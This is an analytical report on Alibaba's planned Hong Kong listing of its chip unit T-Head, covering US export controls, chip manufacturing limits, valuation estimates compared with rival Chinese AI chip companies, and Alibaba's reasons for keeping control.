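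Being on the Pentagon's list bars Alibaba from US defense contracts but not from other business in the United States. From 2027, the Pentagon is also expected to stop buying listed companies' products through other suppliers, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The procurement ban extends to businesses that a company on the list controls, so it should cover T-Head, though T-Head is unlikely to have wanted Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon listing does not by itself prohibit anyone from selling chips, software or factory time to either company, or from buying their shares.

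Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in June, arguing that its designation as a Chinese military company has "no basis in fact or law" (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). On 26 October a federal judge in California stopped the government from enforcing a related ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026). The ruling did not take Alibaba off the list. Listed companies can win in court, however. The Pentagon removed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec in November after an order from another court (Yicai Global, *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List*).

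Being added to the Entity List would be much more serious for T-Head, because the unit could lose access to design software and other American technology. Neither Alibaba nor T-Head is known to be on the list. SMIC has been on it since 2020.

BIS also has a rule that would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by companies on the list. The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If it took effect and BIS added Alibaba to the list, T-Head would be covered automatically for as long as Alibaba owned at least half of it, even if T-Head's shares traded separately in Hong Kong.

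### Nvidia's access to China

T-Head's market depends heavily on how many chips Nvidia can sell in China. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused export licenses for chips much faster than Nvidia's reduced-performance H20. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made the H200 eligible for a license. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, exceeds the policy's limits on both measures.

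The exporter must show that the sale won't make American customers wait longer, and an American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of shipments to US customers. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American buyers, for example, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

The exception covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS might therefore let Nvidia sell H200s to Alibaba for a data center in Shanghai, but it would normally refuse a license to send the same chips to Alibaba's data center in Singapore. It would also normally refuse to let TSMC make an equally fast chip for T-Head.

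China's government has also discouraged purchases of foreign AI chips, mostly through unpublished instructions. In late 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 Nvidia H200s in total, with conditions. It is unclear how many arrived. IDC estimated that Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier.

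The latest US decision restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Exporters also need a license for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licenses.

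Alibaba has a direct interest in this rule. In May 2026 Culper Research accused it of getting restricted Nvidia chips by indirectly funding companies in Southeast Asia, according to bangkokbiznews' *รู้จัก T-Head* (2026). The accusation is unproven, and Culper is a short seller, so it profits when the shares of companies it criticizes fall. If Alibaba rents Nvidia chips abroad, the rule will make it harder to train Qwen on them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so Alibaba could still use such chips to suggest products to its shoppers.

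The policy may not last in this form. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to point out. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over Nvidia's foreign sales, and officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

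Limits on Nvidia give Chinese companies a reason to use T-Head's Zhenwu chips, but limits on foundries and memory make those chips slower and scarcer. The worst combination for T-Head would be renewed Nvidia sales with the foundry and memory rules still in place, and the January rule was a step in that direction. As long as T-Head can sell every chip its suppliers deliver, more H200s would probably lower its prices before its sales volume. Alibaba does not seem to be counting on Nvidia's return, since Eddie Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new chips after 2027.

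### Half a million chips in one cluster

A V900 cluster can in principle have up to 500,000 chips, almost as many as the 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds that T-Head had shipped by April 2026. IDC's estimate for the first half of the year implies a pace of about 280,000 chips a year. At that pace, a cluster of the maximum size would take T-Head's entire output for about 21 months.

Counting chips understates how ambitious this is. If T-Head's claims of a threefold gain for the M890 and another for the V900 are accurate, 500,000 V900s would have as much computing power as 4.5 million 810Es. Most of the chips shipped by April were presumably 810Es, so a single full-size cluster would have about eight times the computing power of everything T-Head had delivered.

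Chinese factories could supply the cluster, but it would take a large share of a year's output. If each V900 contains one piece of silicon measuring 8 square centimeters, a standard wafer has room for about 64 pieces. If 30% of them work, 500,000 chips would require about 26,000 wafers, or 52,000 if each chip contains two pieces. Analysts generally estimate SMIC's 7nm-class output at tens of thousands of wafers a month.

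Memory looks like the tighter limit. At six stacks of high-bandwidth memory per chip, the cluster would need 3 million stacks. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million in 2026, and other Chinese chip designers also want those stacks. CXMT may have beaten that forecast, and Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory, which could leave more of CXMT's output for other designers. But the V900's stacks would probably be taller than the M890's, and taller stacks are harder to make.

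### Would more money produce more chips?

The best argument that T-Head needs money is that money can buy production capacity. Foundries and memory companies often want a deposit before they reserve production, and higher prices at SMIC favor designers that can pay them. A new advanced chip can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and T-Head plans one every year. If its engineers can get 20% more work out of each wafer, China gains computing power without new factories.

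Alibaba could pay for T-Head's growth without outside money. The reported IPO proceeds of US$2 billion to US$3 billion (roughly 14 to 20 billion yuan) are less than Alibaba's average monthly capital spending in the June quarter of 2026. It would probably still welcome the money, because its AI spending has increased its cash outflow. According to Cao, the June increase in T-Head's registered capital was the first in more than three years, which is unusual for a business short of cash.

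T-Head's revenue averages about 36,000 yuan per chip. Even if each chip cost that much to make, 20 billion yuan would pay for about 550,000 of them, or roughly two years of output at the recent pace. T-Head would struggle to find a manufacturer that could make that many extra chips quickly.

Manufacturing capacity, including memory, is the tighter limit, and probably will be through at least 2027. T-Head could use IPO money to outbid other designers for wafers, but this would take supply from competitors and hardly change China's total supply of AI computing. To increase that total much, the money would have to go to SMIC, CXMT and Chinese toolmakers for new production lines, which take years to build and are subject to US controls on the equipment they can use. If the United States relaxed its foundry and memory rules, T-Head could buy capacity in Taiwan and South Korea, and the size of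 its IPO would matter much more.

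## What might T-Head be worth?

JPMorgan analysts estimated in January 2026 that T-Head was worth $25 billion to $62 billion, which is the range journalists quote most often. They published the estimate one day after the first press report of a possible listing. Alibaba hasn't given a valuation and T-Head's accounts aren't public, so every estimate depends on guesses about revenue and on the share prices of other Chinese chip companies, which have fallen far from their peaks.

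### How JPMorgan got its range

Yao, Chang and Liu (2026) had no revenue figure for T-Head, so in *“平头哥”IPO消息是市场情绪催化剂* they assumed that its 2026 revenue would match the average for two rivals, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and the Shanghai-listed Cambricon. They multiplied that revenue by the range of enterprise-value-to-revenue ratios at comparable companies. (Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares, plus its debt, minus its cash.) They called the revenue assumption aggressive and presented the result as an illustration.

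The analysts seem to have used a single revenue figure. If so, the gap between $25 billion and $62 billion comes entirely from the ratios they applied to it, the highest of which was about 2.5 times the lowest, and the range leaves out any uncertainty about revenue. They also warned that the result could change depending on which assets Alibaba puts into the listed company, how T-Head's chips compare with rival products, and how the deal is structured.

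JPMorgan has an interest in Alibaba's plans. It disclosed that it had managed a securities offering for Alibaba or a related company in the previous 12 months, and that it expected to earn or seek investment-banking fees from Alibaba within three months. Banks routinely make such disclosures, and the note did little to promote a listing. AAStocks' *JPM Estimates BABA-W's T-Head Valuation to Be US$25-62B* (2026) reported that the bank thought a listing in 2026 unlikely. JPMorgan expected T-Head to need more than a year to win outside orders, strengthen its governance and produce clearer accounts. T-Head applied to list less than eight months after the note.

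### Later estimates

By March 2026 the American bank Morgan Stanley valued T-Head at between $28 billion and $86 billion, according to the financial website Circlo. The bank's valuation of each New York-listed Alibaba share included $22 for T-Head, or about $49 billion in total at the number of shares implied by Circlo's other figures. Alibaba's market value was then about $282 billion, so Morgan Stanley's range ran from about a tenth to almost a third of that.

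Caixin reported in November that estimates ran from $25 billion to $86 billion. Those figures are the bottom of JPMorgan's range and the top of Morgan Stanley's, so the report probably summarizes the two banks' work and isn't new evidence.

A lower range of $20 billion to $30 billion appeared on the evening of Alibaba's announcement. It came from one unnamed professional investor interviewed by the newspaper 21世纪经济报道, whose article 东方财富网 reposted as *阿里拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市 估值或在200亿至300亿美元* (2026). A day later, 和讯's *估值相差370亿美元，平头哥上市，市场到底在争论什么？* (2026) attributed the same range to "most" professionals without naming any, possibly exaggerating the earlier report.

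和讯 also reports that the Japanese broker Nomura values T-Head together with Alibaba Cloud because T-Head discloses so little, and that it values the combined business at about 8.5 times sales. If T-Head had revenue of 10 billion yuan, that ratio would make it worth about $12.5 billion (at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), half of JPMorgan's lowest figure. But Nomura chose the ratio for a combined business that mostly rents out computing power, so $12.5 billion is a poor estimate of what T-Head would be worth alone.

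### Why investors use sales when there are no profits

Investors usually compare a company's market value with its yearly profit. This doesn't work for a company that loses money, and it gives absurdly large numbers for one that barely breaks even. Many Chinese AI chip designers are in one of these positions. Biren, for example, made a gross profit of 527 million yuan in a recent period and spent 804 million on research and development. Investors therefore use the price-to-sales ratio, which is a company's market value divided by its annual revenue:

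$$\text{price-to-sales ratio} = \frac{\text{market value}}{\text{annual revenue}}$$

Suppose T-Head has annual revenue of 10 billion yuan, which is about the annualized figure Eddie Wu gave in March. Among listed rivals, Biren trades at about 22 times sales and Cambricon at about 54, according to 朝阳资本论's *平头哥单独赴港IPO，阿里要分拆出千亿巨头？* (2026), which uses share prices from 13 November. Biren's ratio would make T-Head worth 220 billion yuan ($32 billion), and Cambricon's would make it worth 540 billion yuan ($79 billion). The higher value is again about 2.5 times the lower, so ten months of new information have not narrowed the range much.

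和讯 works backward from JPMorgan's valuation range and gets value-to-revenue ratios of 18 to 44, which match revenue of about 10 billion yuan at a slightly older exchange rate. JPMorgan's own note, which Yao, Chang and Liu wrote two months before Wu gave his revenue figure, contains no ratio for T-Head.

The price-to-sales ratio still depends on profit, only later. Writing $P$ for market value, $E$ for yearly profit and $S$ for yearly revenue,

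$$\frac{P}{S} = \frac{P}{E} \times \frac{E}{S}$$

If a mature chip designer keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and investors pay 25 times profit, it is worth 7.5 times its revenue. Someone who pays 22 times revenue today therefore needs that revenue to roughly triple just to break even. At 54 times, revenue has to grow about sevenfold. Investors who pay such high ratios are betting on growth, so two companies with the same sales can be worth very different amounts if their growth prospects differ.

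### What happened to the other chip companies

In January the Chinese ratios were far higher. Young, who writes for the business news site Bamboo Works, put Moore Threads and Biren above 200 times sales, compared with 24 for Nvidia and 9.2 for Marvell, another American chip designer. He described Alibaba's plan as opportunistic and wondered whether the Chinese valuations were due for a correction, which later came.

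| Company | Listing | Money raised | First day | Market value | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Shanghai, July 2020 | 2.6 billion yuan | Closed up 230% | 656 billion yuan (10 September) | 54 (13 November) |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | Closed up 425% | 171 billion yuan (10 September) | About 49 (10 September) |
| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | Closed up 693% | 198 billion yuan (10 September) | About 75 (10 September) |
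| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | Closed up 76% | 49 billion yuan (13 November) | 22 (13 November) |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | Closed up 8% | 53 billion yuan (13 November) | 32 (13 November) |
| Enflame | Shanghai, 11 September 2026 | 6.1 billion yuan | Opened up 188% | About 170 billion yuan (11 September) | 88 (13 November) |

The ratios for Moore Threads and MetaX divide their September values by twice their first-half revenue. The other ratios use revenue from the latest 12 months, which gives a growing company a higher ratio. Moore Threads' ratio would be about 67 if calculated that way.

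By 10 September Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren had fallen about 40% to 50% from their highs of the year, according to 证券时报's *燧原科技开盘大涨188%！中一签可浮盈超13万元* (2026). Biren seems to have lost more than 40% again over the next two months. Even Cambricon, the strongest of the group, was worth about a third less in September than on 30 June, when it briefly reached 1 trillion yuan. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock* (2026) reported that no other company on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, had reached that value before.

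Investors' returns depended heavily on when they bought. On 10 September, those who got Moore Threads or MetaX shares in the IPO still had more than three times their money, while those who bought at the first day's close had lost about 40%. The end of lock-ups on early investors' shares explains part of the decline. On 7 September, more than 10 billion yuan of Moore Threads shares became free to trade, and the price fell by the daily limit of 20% (刘, 2026, *上市首日开盘涨188%！燧原科技中一签浮盈超13万元*).

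The ratios fell because revenue grew very quickly as well as because share prices dropped. Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 21 times its level a year earlier, so its ratio would have fallen sharply even if its share price hadn't changed. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan in the same six months, more than in all of 2025, and its net loss shrank by 96%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). MetaX made a small profit in the second quarter, excluding one-off items.

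Enflame's price-to-sales ratios show why it is risky to compare ratios from different articles. 李 (2026), in *燧原科技大涨188%，中一签赚超13万元，腾讯小米已布局*, gives 61.8 times sales at the IPO price. 财新's *AI芯片公司燧原上市开盘涨188% 市值约1700亿元* (2026) reported 171 later the same day, after the shares had almost tripled. Two months later the figure was 88, mostly because it was based on newer accounts. The first two ratios, both from September, use Enflame's 2025 revenue of 990 million yuan, and Enflame took in more than that in the first half of 2026. At its first-day value of about 170 billion yuan, it was already worth about 94 times its revenue for the 12 months to June.

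Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are the most useful comparisons for T-Head because they trade in Hong Kong. Their ratios of 22 and 32 are well below all four in Shanghai, where capital controls and limits on short selling make it hard for outsiders to push high prices down. If T-Head had revenue of 10 billion yuan, the two Hong Kong ratios would make it worth $32 billion to $47 billion. 朝阳资本论 also prefers the Hong Kong companies as a guide and reaches 300 billion yuan ($44 billion), but it assumes revenue of 15 billion yuan, which it calls a midpoint without saying what it is the midpoint of.

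These prices are also for small stakes. Enflame sold only 10% of its shares, and set aside a fifth of those for strategic investors such as Tencent. When few shares trade, a moderate number of eager buyers can push the price above the level at which the whole company could be sold.

### Kunlunxin, the closest case

Baidu, the Chinese search-engine company, is trying to list its own chip unit, Kunlunxin, in almost exactly the way Alibaba plans to list T-Head. Kunlunxin began as an internal team, sells AI accelerators to Baidu and to outside customers, and would remain a Baidu subsidiary after listing. If it lists first, its market value will be a much better guide to T-Head's than Cambricon's or Biren's.

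Kunlunxin raised money as a separate business in April 2021 at a valuation of 13 billion yuan. Its latest private round, in July 2025, valued it at 21 billion yuan (about $3 billion) including the new money, according to 黄. Based on IDC's market shares, T-Head shipped about 1.75 times as many accelerators as Kunlunxin in the first half of 2026. Scaling Kunlunxin's July 2025 valuation by that ratio would make T-Head worth about $5.4 billion, far below every published estimate. That valuation is badly out of date because private investors agreed to it before the chip listings of December 2025. But the gap does show how much the higher estimates depend on investors' enthusiasm since those listings.

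On 2 January 2026 Baidu announced that Kunlunxin had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Press reports at the time suggested it could raise up to $2 billion. In May Kunlunxin also began preparing for a STAR Market listing with CICC as its adviser, starting the formal coaching period that mainland rules require before a company can apply. A listing in both cities would give it access to Shanghai's higher prices, though the mainland exchanges have since become much stricter with chip companies.

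By November there were rumors that Kunlunxin's listing had slipped. Baidu denied them and said that the application was at the confidential stage, but a confidential application can still be late. Kunlunxin had by then waited ten months, compared with about seven for GigaDevice and Montage Technology. Its January application would normally have lapsed in July, before the exchange extended the limit, so Kunlunxin has presumably renewed it. Nothing public explains the wait. The cause could be the regulators' questions, the plan for Shanghai or the fall in chip shares, and T-Head could face any of these too.

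和讯 reports that Baidu supplied 61.5% of its chip unit Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue, down from more than 90% in earlier years. It attributes the figure to a prospectus, but the filing was confidential, so the figure may be unreliable. Kunlunxin's orders from outside Baidu are better established. In China Mobile's 2025 purchase of AI servers, bids using Kunlunxin's P800 chip came first in three lots worth more than 1 billion yuan in total. Alibaba has published no comparable figures for T-Head.

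### Does the reported raise fit the estimates?

雷达财经's *造芯8年送“子”上市，阿里拿下数百亿美元“大结果”？* (2026) cites an IFR article of 9 November for the reported raise of $2 billion to $3 billion. The table compares this raise with the valuations, assuming that T-Head sells only new shares.

| Value after the offering | Share sold for $2 billion | Share sold for $3 billion | Value of a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
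| $20 billion | 10% | 15% | $2.0 billion |
| $25 billion | 8% | 12% | $2.5 billion |
| $30 billion | 6.7% | 10% | $3.0 billion |
| $62 billion | 3.2% | 4.8% | $6.2 billion |

The last column matters because of the minimum public float, the portion of a company's shares that people unconnected with it must hold. Under rules the Hong Kong exchange introduced in August 2025, a company worth more than HK$30 billion (about $3.8 billion) at listing needs a public float of at least 10% of its shares or HK$4.5 billion, whichever is higher. At T-Head's likely size, 10% is higher. Alibaba's shares in T-Head don't count toward the float.

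Alibaba still owned all of the applicant on 10 November, so the IPO would have to supply almost the whole float. To meet the 10% minimum float, a $2 billion sale would require a valuation of no more than $20 billion, and a $3 billion sale no more than $30 billion. These limits match the range that the unnamed investor gave 21世纪经济报道 exactly. Dividing the reported raise by the minimum float is enough to produce that range, though the investor may have reached it independently by studying T-Head's business.

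At JPMorgan's top figure of $62 billion, the public would need to hold $6.2 billion of shares, at least twice the reported raise. T-Head could make up the difference by raising more, Alibaba could sell some of its own shares in the offering, or unconnected investors could buy in beforehand. The exchange could also grant a waiver. Otherwise, if the reported raise is right, T-Head's advisers must have in mind a value near the bottom of the published estimates.

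### Reasons to pay more or less than for rivals

T-Head is much larger than most of the companies in the comparison. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame had combined revenue of about 5.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If Wu's figure is right, T-Head's revenue alone was running at about the same pace, and in September investors valued the four together at more than 600 billion yuan, or roughly $90 billion. IDC counted 265,000 T-Head accelerators in 2025, more than twice as many as either Cambricon or Kunlunxin shipped. (和讯 gives T-Head 16% of the Chinese market that year, but this is its share of shipments by Chinese suppliers. Its share of the whole market was about 7%.)

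Demand for T-Head's chips is also unusually secure. According to Morgan Stanley analysts cited by 和讯, T-Head aims to supply 40% to 50% of the computing power in Alibaba's planned 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. A chip designer without such a parent has to bid for each order. Because T-Head has a full range of data-center chips, it can also earn more from each system than a rival that sells only the accelerator.

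Investors may still doubt that revenue is a good guide to T-Head's value, since Alibaba is both its owner and its main customer. At a fixed price-to-sales ratio, T-Head's valuation rises when Alibaba pays more per chip, even if T-Head sells no more chips. Suppose T-Head sells 280,000 chips a year and Alibaba pays 9,000 yuan more for each. Revenue rises by 2.5 billion yuan, and at 22 times sales T-Head appears to be worth $8 billion more, although the Alibaba group as a whole has earned nothing extra.

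T-Head may well be charging Alibaba low prices at present. 朝阳资本论 found an October tender in which Shaanxi Telecom sought 32 servers with eight M890 accelerators each. It estimates that the servers would cost 80 million to 100 million yuan with installation and a three-year warranty, or 310,000 to 390,000 yuan per accelerator. T-Head's total revenue works out at only about 36,000 yuan per AI chip. Processors, ordinary memory and the seller's margin account for some of this roughly tenfold gap, and the M890 is newer than most of the chips T-Head has shipped. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that T-Head could report much higher revenue if it charged Alibaba closer to market prices. 朝阳资本论 expects a listing to force this change. Investors would then need to work out how much of T-Head's revenue growth came from higher prices rather than from growth in the business.

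Outside sales won't necessarily clear up the problem. According to 和讯, analysts at the research firm Bernstein have suggested that T-Head could sell chips to independent cloud companies that then rent them back to Alibaba. T-Head's accounts would show an outside customer, but Alibaba would still be the user. There is some real outside demand. Yao, Chang and Liu cite a Reuters report that T-Head supplied about 72% of some 23,000 AI chips at a China Unicom data center in Qinghai province. But telecom orders can also pass through Alibaba. In March, Alibaba Cloud won a Guangdong Telecom contract for a large pool of Chinese AI computing equipment with a bid of 207 million yuan.

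Dependence on one customer has not always put investors off. Enflame has the highest ratio in the group, even though Tencent accounted for 84% of its revenue in 2025 and, together with its partners, held about 20% of its shares before the IPO. But Tencent does not control Enflame, and Enflame trades in Shanghai, so Hong Kong investors may be more concerned about T-Head's ties to Alibaba.

Growth is a more serious worry. T-Head shipped only about half as many chips in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so IDC's figures show almost no increase in its pace, while rivals with ratios of 22 or more have been growing very fast. Limited factory capacity may be the reason, and the M890 and V900 should bring in more money per chip. But an investor who pays a rival's ratio is paying for growth that T-Head's shipments do not yet show. If investors took a third off the Hong Kong ratios for this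 and for Alibaba's role, T-Head would be worth about $21 billion to $31 billion on revenue of 10 billion yuan. To reach the top of JPMorgan's range, T-Head would need much higher revenue by the time it lists, or market sentiment would have to return to where it was in January.

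## Why would Alibaba list T-Head and keep control of it?

Alibaba does not need the money from a T-Head IPO. In August 2026 it raised HK$80 billion (about US$10.2 billion) by selling new shares of its own, three to five times the reported size of the T-Head offering. Alibaba probably values the cash less than having a market price for T-Head and shares that T-Head's engineers can sell. It has good reason to keep control of T-Head because its cloud business needs the chips.

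### The reasons Alibaba gives

In its November announcement, Alibaba argues that a listing would help investors value both T-Head and the rest of the group. It also expects the listing to attract investors who want to own only a chip business, improve T-Head's standing with customers and suppliers, and let T-Head sell shares, issue bonds and borrow from banks in its own name.

Investors find T-Head hard to value, but Alibaba is partly responsible. Three weeks before T-Head applied to list, Alibaba published its first results with T-Head merged into the cloud segment. It could disclose T-Head's revenue and profit in its next quarterly report without selling any shares. The advantage of a listing is that T-Head would have to publish audited accounts every year, even when the figures are embarrassing.

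A clearer value for T-Head might not raise Alibaba's own share price much. Suppose investors in Alibaba now value T-Head at $15 billion, and the Hong Kong market values it at $25 billion after the IPO. Alibaba's remaining 90% stake would be worth $22.5 billion, or $7.5 billion more than before. But investors often value a parent's stake in a listed subsidiary below its market price, because the parent rarely sells and may owe tax if it does. At a 30% discount, they would value the stake at $15.75 billion, only $0.75 billion more than before.

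A stronger argument is that a listing would let investors buy the chip business separately. T-Head's revenue is about 10 billion yuan, less than 1% of Alibaba's, which ran at an annual rate of roughly 1.08 trillion yuan in the six months to September. Anyone who buys Alibaba shares for the chips is therefore mostly buying a shopping business. But T-Head's shares would still depend heavily on how much Alibaba spends on data centers, so they would be a less pure bet on Chinese chips than they appear.

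Alibaba's claim about customers and suppliers is the least convincing. A foundry might like to see T-Head's accounts before reserving production for it, but Alibaba's backing is probably more reassuring. A rival cloud company would have reason to hesitate before buying Zhenwu chips, because it would be paying a competitor that might learn how much capacity the rival was adding and would still get the newest chips first. Listing T-Head changes none of this if Alibaba keeps about 90% of the votes, though independent directors and published accounts might make a rival a little less wary.

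Some of Alibaba's cloud rivals also seem willing to buy T-Head's chips without a listing. China Unicom and China Telecom both run cloud businesses. A China Unicom data center has reportedly used the chips, and in October, when Alibaba still owned all of T-Head, a provincial arm of China Telecom sought servers containing them.

Alibaba says a listing would let T-Head raise its own money when it needs to "in the future" (日後有需要時). It does not claim that T-Head is short of money now. Banks may lend more readily to a company with its own shareholders' capital and audited accounts, and Alibaba would not have to guarantee the loans. But as long as Alibaba controls T-Head, the loans will still count as debt in the group's accounts. Alibaba can probably borrow more cheaply than T-Head, so the main benefit is that lenders, rather than Alibaba, would bear more of the risk if T-Head failed.

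### How much money does Alibaba need?

Alibaba is spending far more on AI than its businesses bring in. It announced a plan to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Its capital spending in two quarters of 2026 came to 118 billion yuan, almost a third of that amount.

| Billions of yuan | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
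|---|---|---|---|
| June quarter 2026 | 22.9 | 67.8 | −44.7 |
| September quarter 2026 | 15.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 |

Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The September figure for cash from operations comes from 第一财经. A year earlier, the September-quarter outflow was 21.8 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026). Profit is a poor guide to how much cash Alibaba has for data centers. Its shareholders earned 64.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, but gains on investments and interest came to 73.3 billion, and a rise in the value of a shareholding brings in no cash.

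Alibaba still has plenty of money. At the end of June, before the August share sale, it held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and investments it could sell quickly, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). That would cover about three years of outflow at the pace of those two quarters, although the figure does not subtract Alibaba's debts.

On the November results call, Eddie Wu said investment would be highest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and Alibaba expected positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. He also said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment plan because governments are changing their rules on computing power. The chief financial officer, Toby Xu, promised to invest prudently and to reach positive free cash flow as early as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*.

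Wu linked the forecast return to positive cash flow to larger supplies of T-Head's chips. When Alibaba buys an accelerator from Nvidia, Nvidia keeps the profit, but when it buys from T-Head, only the manufacturing and development costs leave the group. Alibaba probably wants to keep control mainly because an independent T-Head could sell its chips to whoever paid most, which would put the 2028 target at risk.

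### The August share sale

Alibaba sold 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each, and Alibaba (2026) said it would spend all of the net proceeds on AI. It used a general mandate, a standing permission from shareholders to issue new shares up to a set limit without another vote, according to Alibaba's *Pricing of HK$80 Billion Placing of New Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). (Morgan Stanley was among the lead banks and J.P. Morgan had a smaller role, so both banks behind the most-quoted valuations of T-Head were also working for Alibaba.)

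Alibaba priced the share sale on 23 August and expected to complete it three days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba raises HK$80 billion through a share placement to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). It was the largest sale of new shares ever by a company already listed in Hong Kong (RTHK, 2026). If Alibaba only wanted cash for chips, selling new shares was much simpler than an IPO, which takes many months and needs several approvals.

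But the share sale was expensive for existing shareholders. The new shares sold for 8.4% less than the last close, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 8.5%, according to Caixin Global (2026). With about 19 billion shares outstanding before the sale, that took roughly HK$200 billion off Alibaba's market value, two and a half times what the sale raised. Selling the new shares at a discount explains only about 0.3 percentage points of the fall. Investors were presumably reacting mostly to what the sale implied about the cost of AI and to the possibility of more sales.

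The net proceeds were worth about 68 billion yuan, enough to cover most of the 79 billion yuan that flowed out in the June and September quarters.

### Why bother with a much smaller offering?

The best explanation is probably that a listing would let T-Head reward employees with its own shares. Alibaba already pays staff partly in Alibaba shares. On 22 August it granted awards covering 1.93 million shares, according to its *Grant of Awards Pursuant to the 2024 Plan* (2026). Those awards do little to reward an engineer for T-Head's success. Suppose T-Head is worth $25 billion, Alibaba is worth $250 billion including T-Head, and an engineer holds $100,000 of Alibaba shares. If T-Head doubles in value and nothing else changes, the engineer's shares rise to $110,000, whereas $100,000 of T-Head shares would rise to $200,000.

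Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren can all offer engineers listed shares in a chip company. Alibaba could give staff unlisted T-Head shares, but they would have no easy way to sell them. A listing would let them sell easily, even if the IPO were small. But T-Head's shares could fall, as its rivals' did in 2026, and engineers might then wish they had received Alibaba shares instead.

A small IPO also makes larger sales possible later. If T-Head is worth $25 billion and Alibaba holds 90% of it, Alibaba could eventually sell another 39% for almost $10 billion, about as much as it raised in August, and still have a majority. But Hong Kong normally bars a controlling shareholder from selling in the first six months after a listing, and from giving up control in the six months after that.

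Alibaba has already used a listed subsidiary this way. In July 2025, it proposed selling about HK$12 billion of interest-free bonds that holders could exchange for existing shares in Alibaba Health, its Hong Kong-listed healthcare subsidiary (Alibaba, 2025). Investors accept such terms because they profit if the shares rise far enough. Otherwise, they get their money back in 2032, provided Alibaba can pay. T-Head would be much less useful for such a deal if it stayed unlisted, because its shares would have no market price.

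Selling T-Head shares may also be a better way to raise money than selling Alibaba shares. At the August price, Alibaba was worth a little under twice its annual revenue, compared with 22 and 32 times for the two Hong Kong-listed chip companies that most resemble T-Head. Much of that difference reflects the chip companies' faster growth, so their shares are not necessarily overpriced. But if Alibaba's managers think chip shares are overpriced, selling some of T-Head makes financial sense.

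Selling chips to rival cloud companies is a weaker reason for the listing. T-Head can't make enough chips for Alibaba, so selling to others would mostly leave Alibaba with fewer. That reason would be stronger if T-Head had chips to spare.

### What control means in the accounts

Suppose T-Head has revenue of 10 billion yuan and profit of 2 billion. The effect on Alibaba's accounts depends on whether Alibaba controls it.

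| Alibaba's stake | T-Head revenue included | Profit credited to Alibaba's shareholders | Profit credited to minority shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 billion yuan | 2.0 billion yuan | None |
| 90% | 10 billion yuan | 1.8 billion yuan | 0.2 billion yuan |
| 30%, without control | None | 0.6 billion yuan | None |

At 90%, Alibaba still counts all of T-Head's revenue and credits 10% of the profit to minority shareholders. (The table leaves out the adjustments for T-Head's sales to the rest of the group.)

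Minority shareholders also bear their share of a subsidiary's losses. In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba's total net profit was 10.44 billion yuan, but the profit for its own shareholders was 10.54 billion, largely because outside owners of its subsidiaries bore part of those companies' losses.

Alibaba's consolidated cash would also include everything T-Head raised in an IPO, but Alibaba could not spend it freely. If T-Head paid a dividend of 10 billion yuan, 1 billion would go to minority shareholders. A loan from T-Head to Alibaba would be subject to the rules on deals between a listed company and its controlling shareholder. Alibaba would also record no profit from reducing its stake, however high the IPO price, because accounting rules treat a reduction that leaves the parent in control as a transaction among owners.

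### Who gains when the chip price changes?

Alibaba would be T-Head's controlling shareholder and its main customer. It would also rent computing power to many of the companies that might otherwise buy T-Head's chips.

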